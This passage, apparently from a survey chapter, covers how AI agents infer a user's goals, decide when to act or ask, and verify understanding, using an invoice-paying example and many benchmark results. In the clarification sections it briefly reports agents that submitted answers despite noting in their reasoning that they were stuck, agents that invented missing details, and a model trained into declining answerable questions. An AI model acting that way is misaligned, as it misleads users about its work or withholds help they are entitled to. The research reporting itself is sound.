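*AURA*, the system that looks for the need behind a question, makes the link to plan recognition explicit. Before using any tools, it rates the gap between the literal question and the likely need on a scale from 0 to 1. This score sets how many facts it may look up, from none to five. The limit accounted for the improvement in its answers, while its suggestions about which facts to look up were unnecessary. The score was a useful signal to look further but did not reliably estimate how much that would help.

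### Wanting something and being good at getting it

The probabilities in the example depend on assumptions about how the owner behaves when she has each goal. Behaviour alone can't confirm those assumptions. Suppose she pays Harris two weeks late every month. Two explanations fit equally well:

- She wants to pay on time but is bad at keeping track of dates.
- She wants to pay late and is good at it.

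If the first is right, a helpful agent pays on the due date. If the second is right, it waits.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this problem. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour π:

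**p(R) = π**

The observer sees only the person's behaviour, π. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, because one possible planner produces π whatever the person wants. Watching for longer doesn't help, since the result holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. In any reasonable programming language, three useless explanations are among the simplest:

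- The owner wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and always takes the action she wants most.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does, and always takes the action she wants least.

Any sensible explanation of a person's behaviour also has an opposite that is about as simple. If both her wants and the way she pursues them are reversed, the two changes cancel out and her behaviour stays the same. Simplicity is therefore not enough to determine whether she wants to pay her suppliers or avoid paying them.

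Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the useless ones, because it has to include details about human biases. They offer this as a conjecture, and it is less secure than the rest of their argument, because an explanation can be long and still be the shortest one that produces the behaviour. The argument about opposites doesn't depend on this conjecture.

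People can work out what others want because they assume a lot about them. The bookkeeper assumes that the owner is reasonably competent and doesn't want to receive angry letters. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and the agent's designers would have to supply them.

The assumptions can be modest. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal, which rules out an owner who always does what she wants least, or that the observer knows what the person wants in some tasks. Under the second assumption, if an owner's calendar says "pay De Vries by Friday" and she pays the following Wednesday, the agent can learn that she runs late and allow for this when interpreting her payments to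 Harris.

Shah and colleagues tested both approaches on simulated people with biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness. Learning how a person plans could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But learning required a neural network to imitate the planning, and the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit. They concluded that agents need some built-in knowledge of human biases.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) gives more reason for optimism. In its simulations, small errors in the model of the person did not cause large errors in the inferred reward, as long as the model was likely to meet certain conditions. An agent can therefore probably cope with an owner who occasionally forgets a date. But if she always pays one supplier late, the agent would still need her to explain why, or some other evidence about her aims.

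### Plans that rest on mistakes

A competent person can still act on a false belief. Suppose the owner writes, "Move $3,000 out of savings so the Harris payment goes through," but the payment went through yesterday. The agent could understand her plan correctly, carry it out, and needlessly lose her some interest.

Martha Pollack, a computer scientist, studied such cases in the 1980s. In one of her examples, someone asks for a hospital's phone number in order to talk to Kathy, but Kathy has already gone home. A helpful answer gives her home number. Plan recognisers of the time were generally built on the assumption that the person's beliefs about which actions would work matched the system's own, so they had no good way to represent a plan that made sense to the person but would fail. Pollack kept the two sets of beliefs separate to solve this problem.

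With that separation, the agent can recognise that the owner wants to pay Harris and that she mistakenly thinks the account is short. It shouldn't silently ignore the transfer, because she may know about a second payment that the agent doesn't know about. It should tell her that the payment has cleared.

Some methods infer beliefs along with preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) does this for simulated people who have false beliefs or give in to nearby temptations. Allowing for mistakes makes the problem harder, because the same few actions often fit several combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases.

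### Goals that are not on the list

The agent assigns zero probability to any goal missing from its list, such as selling the company. New evidence only multiplies that probability, so it stays at zero and the agent can never discover the goal. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures how much behaviour reveals about a goal, relative to the goals the observer considers possible. With N equally likely goals, behaviour can reveal at most log₂N bits, or 1.58 bits for three goals, however long the agent watches.

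A partial remedy is to add "something else" to the agent's list of possible goals. Suppose this option starts with a probability of 5 percent, and the owner opens an invoice from five years ago, which is 20 times as likely under "something else" as under the listed goals. The probability of "something else" rises to 51 percent. A second such invoice, if it counts as separate evidence, raises it to about 95 percent. The agent still can't identify her goal, but it has evidence that its list is unreliable. However, this method requires someone to estimate how people behave when they have a goal that nobody thought of.

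### A person who wants the agent to understand

Delegation allows intended recognition, because the owner wants the agent to succeed and can change what she does to make her goal clearer.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model this situation as a game between a human and a robot. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. It has these elements:

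| Element | Meaning | With the invoices |
|---|---|---|
| S | Possible states of the world | Which invoices are open, checked or paid |
| Aᴴ and Aᴿ | The person's and the agent's possible actions | She writes or corrects; the agent checks or pays |
| T | The chance of each next state, given the current state and both actions | A payment usually clears, but may fail |
| Θ | The possible values of θ, which describes what the person wants | How much she values a supplier's goodwill compared with a discount |
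| R | The reward for each state and pair of actions, given θ | How good it is for her that the agent pays now |
| P₀ | The probabilities of the starting state and θ | What the agent assumes about owners in general |
| γ | How much later rewards count | How much she cares about next month |

Only the person observes θ, but both players receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The agent therefore benefits from learning what she wants, and she benefits from teaching the agent.

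In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples.

| What the person makes | Value to her | What the robot then makes | Value to her | Total |
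|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She would make two staples if she had no robot, but the robot would take that choice as a sign that she strongly prefers staples. By making one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.10 on the robot's. The pair does best if she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55).

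So people who are teaching may deliberately act in ways that would be inefficient if they were alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a map, with 500 random sets of preferences. The robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after ones that just collected the most reward. An agent that expects only efficient behaviour could misread such teaching. If the owner slowly opens every delivery note to show that it matters, the agent might conclude that she enjoys reading them.

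These games are hard to solve. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), planning over everything the robot might come to believe is still too slow to do while the robot is working. The paper gives an exact solution for problems where a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a version where the two players interact repeatedly. It proves that, if a widely believed conjecture about computation is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the reward of the best joint strategy. This is a worst-case limit, so ordinary tasks may be easier.

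Early experiments were also small, typically with no more than about ten possible values for the person's preferences. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extended the approach to a Minecraft-like building game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The person in the model still knows her own goal and keeps it fixed, so the model doesn't describe an owner who has never decided what should happen when a delivery is two boxes short.

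### Combining instructions with actions

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant called CLIPS that approximates an assistance game. It assumes that the person has a plan for both of them and mentions only a few important steps of it, since long instructions take effort. CLIPS then works as follows:

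1. For each possible goal, a planner works out what the person and the assistant would do together.
2. CLIPS compares the person's actions with each plan.
3. A language model estimates how likely the person's sentence would be as a short summary of each plan.
4. CLIPS combines both kinds of evidence into a probability for each goal.
5. It chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across those goals.

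CLIPS doesn't count its own actions as evidence of the person's goal. If it did, it might infer from its inaction so far that the goal required no help.

Tests of CLIPS used 30 puzzles, in which a person tries to reach one of four gems behind locked doors, and 25 household tasks. In one puzzle, the person asks for one red key but needs two to reach the gem, so CLIPS collects both. In a household task, the person puts three plates on a table and asks for forks and knives, and the assistant must infer that three of each are needed.

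The table shows the average probability that each method assigned to the true goal. For the puzzles, it also shows what share of the offered help was correct.

| Method | True goal, puzzles | Correct help, puzzles | True goal, household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS, with words and actions | 74% | 97% | 63% |
| Words only | 55% | 90% | 37% |
| Actions only | 31% | 43% | 25% |
| GPT-4V | 29% | 39% | – |
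| Average of human judges | 67% | 83% | – |

A perfect score at identifying the true goal was impossible because some puzzles didn't contain enough evidence. CLIPS could still help in those cases. In one, it had to choose between two red doors and unlocked the one that led to two possible gems. An assistant that interpreted only the literal request chose the right help much less often. With CLIPS, the pair also reached the goal 1.26 to 1.68 times as fast as with the other methods.

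These results favour interpreting words and actions together, but the conditions suited CLIPS. It helped a simulated person who followed the kind of joint plan CLIPS assumes, and it could check every possible goal because there were at most a dozen. GPT-4V is an old model and received only the final picture of each puzzle, so its low score is weak evidence about current models. In practice, an agent told to "pay the Harris invoice" when there are two should consider which one the owner has open on her screen.

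### Designing work so that goals show sooner

Designers can also change a setting so that people's goals become clear earlier. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) introduced a measure called worst-case distinctiveness, which is the largest number of actions that someone following an efficient plan can take before the goal becomes clear.

In the earlier grid, M is three squares straight up from the start, and L and R are two squares to the left and right of M. A person can move up three times and still be on a shortest route to L or R, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 3. Adding walls along both sides of the middle column, with only the starting row left open, forces anyone heading for L to go left immediately and anyone heading for R to go right. The first move then reveals the goal, so the measure falls to 0 without any route becoming longer.

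Designers have this kind of control over places such as airports, the example used by Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019). Designers can also change procedures. *Plan Recognition Design* (Mirsky, Stern and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from soccer. A player defends by running and then blocking, and attacks either by running and kicking in any order or by blocking and then kicking. After the player runs, both goals are still possible, so the measure is 1. If the coach drops the attack that uses running, the first action reveals the player's goal.

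A redesign has to keep every goal achievable, but it may remove a method people liked. Mirsky and colleagues found that removing a single rule often brought the measure close to the best possible value, so the loss may be small. They also distinguish recognising a goal from recognising the whole plan, which can require more observations. For example, an agent may know that the owner is paying Harris but not which account the owner will use.

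The original measure assumes that people act efficiently. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) extends it to people who don't, for example because they give too much weight to immediate rewards.

In the invoice example, suppose the owner opens the email, the invoice and the order whether she means to pay or complain. Her goal can then stay hidden for those three actions. If her mail program had buttons marked "Pay", "File" and "Dispute", her first click would reveal it. The click would take her a second, but she would again be choosing from a designer's list, which wouldn't include goals such as selling the company.

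### Finding goals the person left out

Language models could in principle find a missing goal by comparing a request with the plan behind it. Sikes and Sreedharan tested this experimentally in *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (November 2026). In their motivating example, a bank customer asks a chatbot to pay the rent. She expects a credit card payment at the end of the month, but the chatbot pays immediately from her current account and triggers overdraft fees.

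The researchers generated 500 planning problems, 100 in each of five domains. In each problem, a simulated person had two to six goals, and the robot's instructions left out at least one of them. She also had two to four false beliefs about the starting situation, so her plan wouldn't work. The language models received the robot's instructions, the real situation, the person's view of it and her plan, and had to list all her goals. An answer counted as fully correct only if it included every goal and added no others.

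None of the models asked a question unprompted. This is weak evidence about how they would behave with a real user, because the prompts asked directly for a list of goals. In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write questions, had another model answer them, and then asked for the goals again. The table shows the percentage of fully correct lists when the final request used the same wording in both experiments.

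| Domain | Gemma, before | Gemma, with answers | Qwen, before | Qwen, with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 13 | 42 | 19 | 27 |
| Making sandwiches | 20 | 18 | 24 | 13 |
| Truck deliveries | 31 | 32 | 39 | 31 |
| Planetary rovers | 22 | 21 | 52 | 37 |
| Satellites | 4 | 8 | 12 | 11 |

Some runs didn't finish, so each figure covers 61 to 100 problems. A second wording, which stated that the robot's goals were incomplete, improved Gemma's results in all five domains and Qwen's in three.

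The answers often led the models to add goals that the person didn't have. With the wording used in the table, the share of lists with such extras rose from 17 to 33 percent for Gemma and from 11 to 36 percent for Qwen. One possible cause is that the model playing the person, which received the true goals, sometimes mixed false statements into its answers. It also often listed the goals outright, which makes the low scores more surprising, since a model given a complete list needed only to copy it. Both models in the table are small, at 26 and 27 billion parameters, and the researchers tested none of the strongest models of late 2026.

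## Deciding when the agent should act, ask or wait

When the owner wrote "Deal with this one from Harris", the agent estimated an 82 percent chance that she wanted the invoice paid. It lowered the estimate to 26 percent after considering that she had opened Harris's price list. The agent still has to use such an estimate to decide whether to pay the invoice, leave it alone or ask her. Paying whenever the chance is 82 percent would be wrong nearly one time in five, while asking about every invoice would leave her with much of the work she meant to hand over.

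### When to act without asking

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, derived a rule for this from decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. The agent considers one goal the person may have, G, and one action that would serve it, A. Each of the four possible outcomes gets a utility, which is a number for how good it is for the person. Invented figures for the Harris invoice might be:

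| | She wants it paid (G) | She doesn't (¬G) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays (A) | 1 | 0 |
| The agent waits (¬A) | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Waiting gets 0.4 when she wants the bill paid, because she can still pay it herself. If p is the probability that she has the goal, the expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

**EU(act) = p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G) = p**

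**EU(wait) = p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G) = 0.9 − 0.5p**

The two are equal when p = 0.9 − 0.5p, which gives a threshold of 0.6. Above that the agent should pay, and below it the agent should wait. For any four utilities, the threshold is

**p\* = W / (W + M)**

where W is what she loses if the agent acts when it shouldn't (0.9 − 0 = 0.9) and M is what she loses if it fails to act when it should (1 − 0.4 = 0.6). If the two mistakes were equally bad, the agent should act whenever she is more likely than not to want the action.

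### Adding the option to ask

Asking usually turns out worse than doing the right thing unprompted, because it takes the person's time, but better than doing the wrong thing. Suppose asking has a utility of 0.9 if she wants the invoice paid and 0.7 if she doesn't. Then

**EU(ask) = 0.9p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 + 0.2p**

Asking is better than waiting once p passes 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, and paying is better than asking once p passes 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88. At 26 percent, the agent should therefore leave the payment alone. At 82 percent it should ask, although it would have paid if it could not ask.

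The thresholds move when the stakes change. Mistakenly making a payment that nobody can reverse might be worth −4. This is outside Horvitz's scale of 0 to 1, but extending the scale does not by itself move the thresholds.

| Situation | What changes | Wait below | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary payment | – | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Irreversible payment | Paying wrongly falls from 0 to −4 | 0.29 | 0.98 |
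| Bill due today | Waiting wrongly falls from 0.4 to 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| Owner in a meeting | Both utilities of asking fall by 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

When the payment is irreversible, the agent should ask even if it is 97 percent sure. If it couldn't ask, the confidence it needs before paying would rise from 60 to 89 percent. When the owner is in a meeting, asking is best only within a very narrow range of confidence, and that range would disappear if interrupting her were slightly more disruptive.

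An agent that needs high confidence before taking an irreversible action may not have to ask many questions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, found that only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible. But about half of the actions were in software engineering, and an agent that pays bills would take irreversible actions more often.

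The rule also depends on the agent's probabilities being accurate. An agent that reports 98 percent confidence when it is right only 80 percent of the time will make irreversible payments that it should have asked about.

### LookOut

Horvitz used the rule in LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook mail program. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. It was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the probability, it did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct. Users could set the utilities or the two thresholds.

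LookOut could also do less when it was unsure. If it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the likely week. If the user ignored its question, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Horvitz also found that people spent more time on longer messages before they wanted the calendar, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with them. The paper explains the design in detail but doesn't measure whether people scheduled meetings better with it.

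### The value of a question

Horvitz's rule covers one question about one goal. An agent handling invoices could ask dozens of questions, so it needs a way to compare them. The usual measure is the expected improvement in its best action:

**Value of a question = expected utility of the best action after the answer − expected utility of the best action now**

Without asking, the agent's best action on the Harris invoice is to pay, with an expected utility of 0.82. If it asks and the owner answers correctly, it pays in 82 percent of cases and waits in 18 percent, for an average utility of 0.82 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.9 = 0.982 before accounting for the drawbacks of asking. The answer therefore raises expected utility by 0.162. In the figures above, asking lowers utility by 0.1 if she wants the bill paid and 0.2 if she doesn't, which averages 0.118. This is less than the gain, so the agent should ask.

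A question is worth nothing if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer. For this reason, the most uncertain detail isn't always the one to ask about. Suppose the agent has two doubts about a $400 invoice:

- It has no idea whether the owner wants the invoice filed by date or by supplier. A wrong guess would cost her a dollar's worth of time.
- It is 95 percent sure that the supplier's new bank details are genuine. Paying a fraudster would lose her $400, and holding a genuine bill would cost her $5.

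The filing is much more uncertain than the bank details (1 bit of entropy compared with 0.29), but asking about it would save her only 50 cents on average. If the agent didn't ask about the bank details, paying the bill would cost her an average of $20 and holding it would cost her $4.75. The agent would therefore hold the bill, so asking would save her $4.75 on average. If each question takes up $2 worth of her attention, the agent should ask about the bank details and guess about the filing.

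In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models do this calculation. The model estimates how likely each possible user intention is, simulates the answers to each question, and asks the best question only if its value exceeds the penalty for asking. In one comparison, the penalty per question was the same whether the model was guessing an animal, for a reward of 1, or diagnosing an illness, for a reward of 10. The model asked more questions about the illness, whereas a fixed confidence threshold would not have accounted for the difference in stakes.

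The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 settings, but it did worse when the penalty for asking questions was high. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, so it would have done better never to ask. The comparison favored the alternatives because the researchers reported only their best result from several configurations. The models' probabilities were less reliable for illnesses than for animals, which is a concern because the calculation matters most when the stakes are high.

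*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) sets a standard that requires an agent to look or ask, however unlikely it is that something conflicts with the request. The owner's rule about delivery notes works the same way. Looking for the note takes the agent a moment, and the rule protects the owner even if the agent misjudges how likely a conflict is.

### Telling complete requests from incomplete ones

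Before an agent can apply any of these rules, it has to detect that something is missing. *Ambig-SWE*, a 2026 ICLR paper, separately tests three abilities: detecting that a request is incomplete, asking useful questions, and using the answers. The study used 500 real software bug reports and, for each, a shorter version written by a model that left out important details. Agents worked from the full report, the short one alone, or the short one plus a simulated user who had the full report and could answer questions.

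Agents required to ask solved up to 74 percent more of the problems with short reports than agents that couldn't ask. At the largest gain, an agent that solved 20 problems in 100 without asking would solve about 35. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 89 percent of the success rate it had with full reports, while Llama 3.1 reached only 54 percent of its own.

The agents did much worse when they had to decide whether to ask. The researchers gave them a mix of full and short reports, with prompts that varied in how strongly they encouraged questions.

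| Model and encouragement to ask | Incomplete reports it didn't ask about | Complete reports it asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, neutral | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, neutral | 81% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, moderate | 9% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, strong | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, any | 100% | 0% |

When encouraged to ask questions, Llama asked about nearly every report, so it distinguished short reports from full ones no better than Qwen, which stayed silent. Only the two Sonnet models ever distinguished them with more than 80 percent accuracy, even though the two kinds of report looked very different. These models date from 2024 and 2025.

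Models from early 2026 also had trouble asking for missing information. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated colleague. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91 percent of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the facts. When it had to ask for the missing ones, it solved 39 percent, the best result of the four models. No model solved more than 10 percent of the programming tasks when it had to ask.

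An agent had to recover every missing fact to pass, so these rates overstate how often a single gap would cause a failure. In the transcripts, the two GPT models seldom noticed that a fact was missing. Claude often did, but in 45 percent of one class of its failures, it said in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found a similar pattern in ten older models answering factual questions. When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most of the models correctly labelled 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. When just given the questions, they nearly always answered, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only 5 percent of the ambiguous questions. But many of the models also labelled clear questions as ambiguous, so the 60 to 80 percent figure overstates how well they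 recognised ambiguity. According to *AgentAbstain* (2026), other studies have found that models ask too little, especially late in a conversation, and tend to invent missing details when using tools.

### Whether training for helpfulness discourages questions

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that training models on people's ratings of single replies encourages them to guess rather than ask. A rater comparing a full answer with a clarifying question can see how the answer is useful, but not what the question would have led to. If the answer happens to fit the rater's interpretation, the model isn't penalised for guessing.

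They tested a remedy in which simulated users reply to the model's question, see the resulting answer, and only then choose between asking and answering directly. If both work equally well, the direct answer is preferred, so that models don't learn to ask needlessly. Models trained this way scored 4 to 5 points higher at giving different users the answers they wanted. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the test shows that a different rating method helps, not what happened when commercial models were trained.

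*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence. The researchers had models replace the teacher, supporter or persuader in real conversations. On average, the models were 77.5 percent less likely than the people to ask a clarifying or follow-up question or to acknowledge what the other person had said. The researchers concluded that training on preferences makes models do these things less often, but one of their comparisons is less clear. In conversations about emotional support, a Mistral model asked follow-up questions in 20 percent of its replies before such training and 16 percent afterwards, but it acknowledged the other person more often after the training. It hardly ever asked for clarification before or after.

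Newer evidence from actual use is more encouraging. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks. Across 500,000 sessions, its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic had Claude classify the sessions, and warns that the agent may have asked unnecessary questions or stopped at the wrong moments. Complex tasks also aren't always ambiguous, so these findings don't contradict the test results.

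The specific reward used in training seems to matter more than training a model to be helpful in general. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for questions that recovered a missing fact, and penalised irrelevant or repeated ones. The model got better at asking questions and finishing tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with programming. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) scores a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer. Rewards can also make a model too cautious. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a model that faced no penalty for declining answerable questions declined far more of them, and its accuracy on those questions dropped sharply.

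### Training a model to ask better questions

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to ask about details missing from a request. They took very detailed descriptions of photographs, split each into separate facts, removed between one and 15 of them, and had a model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request for an image. Qwen3-8B questioned a simulated user who had the full description, then wrote its own description. Its reward was the share of the missing facts that it recovered.

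When the models could ask a patient simulated user one question per missing fact, the trained model recovered 78 percent of the facts and the original recovered 28 percent. When neither could ask anything, they recovered about 14 and 15 percent, so the improvement came from better questions.

The researchers then tested both models with 76 people in 456 sessions. Each person looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it and answered up to 15 questions, but could stop whenever they liked.

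| Average per session | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People answered 43 percent fewer questions and finished 18 percent sooner, and their images improved more on the similarity score. Software calculates that score by comparing images, so the table doesn't show whether people could see the difference or liked the results better. Each question was also about 21 words longer. People may have stopped sooner because they had said enough, as the researchers suggest, but the longer questions may also have tired them.

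The experiment is stronger evidence about what to ask than about when to stop asking. In the sessions with people, both models kept asking questions until the person wanted to stop. When the trained model could decide when to stop with simulated users, it stopped too soon and recovered 7 to 13 points less of the missing information. The participants could also look at the photograph throughout, so they could find the answer to nearly every question, whereas an owner deciding how to treat a late supplier has nothing similar to consult.

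### When in the task to ask

An agent can ask a good question too late for the answer to help. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed one piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it at a set point while the agent worked. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing information | Never supplied | After 10% of the work | After 50% | After 90% |
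|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal, such as what to produce | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% |
| An input, such as which data to use | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% |

These figures come from one of the three benchmarks, and some are based on few cases. The general pattern makes sense because every step depends on the goal, while an input affects only the steps that use it. On this evidence, the agent should ask which suppliers the owner means before it starts, but it could wait to ask where she keeps the delivery notes. Gulati and colleagues also state that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but their own results contradict this for missing rules. On programming tasks, supplying a missing rule after 90 percent of the work still raised success from 56 to 68 percent.

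In 300 further sessions where models could choose to ask questions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent, on average about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", which seems harsh because every task had something missing.

Agents can't always know what to ask at the start. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the written task, its questions uncovered 11 percent of the missing facts, compared with 61 percent once it could explore the database. An agent should probably look around briefly without changing anything, ask about the goal, and then begin.

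### What questions cost the person

A question takes time to answer and interrupts whatever the person is doing. Suppose the owner loses five minutes of concentration to each interruption and needs one minute for each answer. Six questions asked separately would take 36 minutes of her time, but a single list of all six would take 11. The Friday list in her longer request saves time in this way.

Dong and colleagues penalize every question equally, which is convenient but probably wrong, since a tenth question is more annoying than a first. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) models people's reactions more closely. It treats wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions as separate sources of dissatisfaction, and its penalty for irrelevant questions grows as the conversation reveals more of what the user wants.

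Some questions waste time because the agent could have found the answer itself. In *Ambig-SWE*, the Claude Sonnet models searched the code before asking. With about four questions per task, Claude Sonnet 4 obtained nearly as much information as Qwen 3 Coder did with six. Other questions are relevant but the person can't answer them. DeepSeek's model often asked about technical details that the person reporting a fault wouldn't have known. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a small model to favor questions about details that affect success and that the user is likely to know. The model matched GPT-5 while asking 41 percent fewer questions.

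The choice is hardest when the person hasn't decided what they want. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of behavioural research which found that people often answer questions without holding an opinion, or form a preference on the spot from cues in the question. The paper is about the ratings that developers use in training, but people could answer an agent's questions in the same way.

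An unreliable answer is worth much less than a reliable one. In the Harris example, the question was worth 0.162 because the owner was certain to answer correctly. If there were a one in five chance that she answered incorrectly, the value would fall to about 0.031. That is well below the 0.118 penalty for asking, so the agent should no longer ask.

The agent may do better to show her two or three drafts instead. Claude Code stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35 percent of stops, compared with 13 percent for clarifying a vague request. For a payment, the agent can set it up at the bank and leave it for her to release.

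## Checking that the agent has understood

An agent that has confidently taken "supplier" to include the landlord won't ask about it, so the owner has to find the mistake herself. Milewski and Lewis borrowed three kinds of control over delegated work from management. These apply before, during and after the task. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that software developers already use all three with their agents. They set limits and plan the work with the agent beforehand, watch it work, and review the result.

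| When | What the check catches | What it costs | How a misunderstanding shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Misread words, missing steps, wrong order | Reading time before any work gets done | A name, step or test result she didn't expect |
| During | Departures from the plan, stalled work, new facts | Interruptions, and delays while the agent waits | A payment she refuses to release |
| After | Instructions that the agent followed but that missed the goal | Checking time, plus repairs | A supplier's records disagree with hers |

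### Before the agent starts

The easiest check is to have the agent restate the task. "I will pay the supplier invoices" is useless, because it sounds right whether or not the agent counts the landlord as a supplier. A list of the companies it would pay is much better, since the user would spot the landlord's name in seconds.

The agent can also show its plan, which would reveal that it would pay before checking the delivery. Plans are harder to judge than lists of names, though. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people using agents as everyday assistants, some participants did not notice that the agent's chosen itinerary conflicted with the task's requirements, even though they were involved in carrying out the plan. Asking the agent to refine its plan may not help, because a preliminary study, *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), suggests that people may then trust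 the plan more without getting any better at judging it.

A draft or trial run leaves her less to imagine, and many of the professionals who wrote briefs for Petridis and colleagues wanted to see work before the AI went further. She could test the agent on old invoices without letting it pay, as she might test a script. If it would have paid Harris twice, its total would differ from what was actually paid. Checking last month's forty invoices might take a quarter of an hour, but it would cover only the situations that came up that month.

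### Turning a request into tests

She could also check situations that haven't come up yet. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) defines its title term as the automatic translation of an informal request into specifications that a computer can check. The simplest specifications are tests, which pair an input with the output the person expects. Others are conditions that software checks whenever the program runs, or logical statements that it can prove for every possible input. The most complete are written in specialised languages, and the program can be generated from them.

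Lahiri's example is the request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. It has two reasonable readings, and most inputs don't distinguish them:

| Input | Keep one copy of each number | Drop every number that appears twice |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 4 |

If the owner writes "leave out duplicate invoices" and Harris sends the same bill twice, an agent that leaves out only the extra copy pays the bill once, while an agent that leaves out both copies doesn't pay it at all. The owner may not see the ambiguity in her sentence, but she can easily say what should happen to the two copies.

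Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a system called TiCoder that looks for such inputs. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests. TiCoder runs every program on every test and scores each test by how evenly it divides the programs:

**score = size of the smaller group / size of the larger group**

If three of six programs pass a test and three fail, the test scores 1, and either answer from the user eliminates half of the programs. A five-to-one split scores 0.2, and a test on which all six agree scores 0. The user marks the highest-scoring test as right or wrong, and TiCoder discards the programs that disagree with the user's answer.

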